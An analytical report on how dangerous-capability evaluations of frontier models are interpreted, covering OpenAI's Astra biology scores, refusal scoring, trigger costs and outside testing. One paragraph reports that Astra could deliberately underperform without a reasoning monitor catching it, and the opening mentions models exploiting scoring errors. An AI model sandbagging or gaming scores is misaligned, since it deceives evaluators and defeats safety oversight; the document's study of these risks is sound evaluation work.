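Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model cannot complete an attack and a 50% chance that it completes the attack in 10% of runs. After ten failures, the probability that the model can complete the attack is still 26%. One genuine completion raises that probability to 100%. If 1% of runs end in a false success, for example because the model exploited a scoring error, at least one recorded success in ten runs raises the probability to only 88%. The evaluator should therefore read the log before treating a recorded success as proof.

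Partial scores can strengthen the case for ruling out a capability. If all ten runs stop at step 3, which the attack requires, and many more steps remain, that is better evidence than ten failures with no record of where they occurred. But it doesn't show whether the model could help a user who can do step 3 without it, or whether it could carry out a different attack.

OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for biology because Astra scored too low on all four current tests. In these tests, a model must predict the results of biological experiments.

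| Prediction test | Astra's best result | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Virus packaging | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Protein function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Virus entry into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

All four tests concern biological design, which OpenAI considers one of several bottlenecks. Failing at design is good evidence that a model couldn't complete the whole process alone, but weaker evidence that it couldn't help an expert, who might supply the missing skill. The pass marks are also uncertain. OpenAI says three of them are difficult to set, and it based those three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

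OpenAI treated Astra as reaching the High level for biology because it scored above the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, although OpenAI acknowledged that later laboratory studies might change this. One of the three results depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the threshold of 80%. Counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90%. If these figures describe one attempt at each question, Astra answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong, and would have scored 86% with the refusals left out.

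Counting refusals as successes gives an upper limit on a model's score. This is sensible when the aim is to rule a capability out, because if the upper limit is below the threshold, the score without refusals would be too. But a score above the threshold, counted this way, is poor evidence that the model has the capability, since it might have answered the refused questions incorrectly. OpenAI therefore called the High rating a precaution.

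A model can also get a high partial score and still fall below a risk threshold. Astra was tested on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It fixed 78% of them but fell short of the indicative threshold for High self-improvement. Whether 78% is low depends on the threshold, which depends on how much of a research engineer's work is fixing bugs.

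Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is a particular problem when tests are used to rule out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests without being caught when OpenAI told it to evade detection. In one test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's reasoning identified fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly tried to sandbag. There is no sign that Astra did this in the biology tests, but the possibility weakens any argument that relies on low scores. It doesn't weaken the evidence from a completed attack, because a model can't succeed at something it is unable to do.

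### The cost of acting too early or too late

Since the evidence is rarely conclusive, the choice of trigger depends on how much harm would come from acting too early or too late. Acting too early restricts a model that is below the threshold, which delays research, uses computing for monitoring and keeps useful tools from defenders, while acting too late leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

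The table compares three triggers on 100 hypothetical models, 20 dangerous and 80 safe. One unit of loss is the loss from one unnecessary restriction.

| Trigger | Dangerous models missed | Safe models restricted | Total cost if a miss costs 0.5 | If a miss costs 3 | If a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least half the steps | 1 | 32 | 32.5 | 35 | 52 |
| At least one completion in ten runs | 5 | 8 | 10.5 | 23 | 108 |
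| Completion of most runs | 12 | 1 | 7 | 37 | 241 |

A safe model can finish the test if, for example, the test has no defenders and a real target would. With these numbers, the partial-progress trigger is best if a miss is more than six times as bad as an unnecessary restriction. If a miss is between one and six times as bad, a single completion is the better trigger. Requiring a high completion rate is best only if a miss is less bad than an unnecessary restriction, which is hard to believe for the disasters these frameworks cover.

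Whether a single end-to-end completion or partial progress is the best trigger for restricting a model depends on how likely a missed dangerous model is to cause a disaster. No capability test measures that probability. Suppose restricting a safe model costs $1 billion and a disaster causes $200 billion in damage. If a missed dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a miss costs $2 billion on average, twice as much as restricting a safe model, and a single completion is the best trigger. If the chance is 10%, a miss costs $20 billion on average, and partial progress is the best trigger.

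The choice of trigger also depends on who suffers the losses. A developer bears much of the loss from a delay, while other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster. If the developer in the second example expected to suffer only a tenth of the damage, its ratio would be 2 instead of 20, and it would prefer to wait for a completion. This is a reason to let someone other than the developer set the trigger, although a regulator who gets blamed for disasters but not for delays might require action too early.

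### Two-level triggers

A developer can tie different safeguards to different results. It can treat partial progress as an alert that triggers closer testing and easily adopted precautions, then hold off on more demanding measures until a model completes the full task or provides clear uplift. OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives work somewhat like this, as do Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. OpenAI's framework also lets it start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.

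In the invented example, the partial-progress trigger would raise an alert for 19 dangerous models and 32 safe ones. Suppose each alert costs 0.1 units, and that closer testing then leads the developer to restrict 17 of the dangerous models and 4 of the safe ones. The total cost, if a miss costs r units, is

51 × 0.1 + 4 + 3r = 9.1 + 3r.

If a miss counts as 3 units, the two-level rule's total is 18.1, compared with 23 for the best single trigger. The two-level rule has the lowest total of the four when a miss counts as between about 0.9 and 11.5 units. Above that range, restricting every model that raises an alert gives a lower total, because closer testing clears two dangerous models.

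Developers might ignore the alerts, though. A developer that followed up a random half of them would miss 11.5 dangerous models on average. With each miss counted as 3 units, the total loss would rise to about 39, more than for any single trigger. OpenAI's framework allows this, since the Safety Advisory Group can choose when to request deep dives even if automated tests suggest a model is close to Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI did act on preliminary results, within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule Critical out.

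Alerts are also easy to ignore when every new model triggers one, because they then give no reason for new testing, even if the risk is growing. OpenAI thinks two of the three biology tests on which Astra exceeded the High threshold may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. Evaluators can replace a saturated test, but they then have to set a new pass mark, often with little evidence about where it should be.

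The other main objection is that developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so they could choose ones that are unlikely to trigger an alert. OpenAI replaced two of its three Critical biology tests around the time it assessed Astra. It also published the old results, and Astra was far below both thresholds (0% against 30%, and 11% against 90%), so the change didn't affect the verdict. OpenAI also had a good reason to retire the first test, because the name of a setting had revealed part of the answer to earlier versions of the model. Publishing old and new results together is useful because readers can see whether the choice of test changed the outcome.

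Developers can also require some safeguards whatever the score. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release. Such rules reduce the damage from a missed alert, but developers still need a threshold to decide when ordinary protections are no longer enough.

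Outside testers more directly address the worry that developers choose their own tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company. They are to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which leaves open who decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI has separately called for stronger public institutions to test models before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, on a range the institute had designed itself, but its results for the original Astra appeared almost three months after OpenAI released that model.
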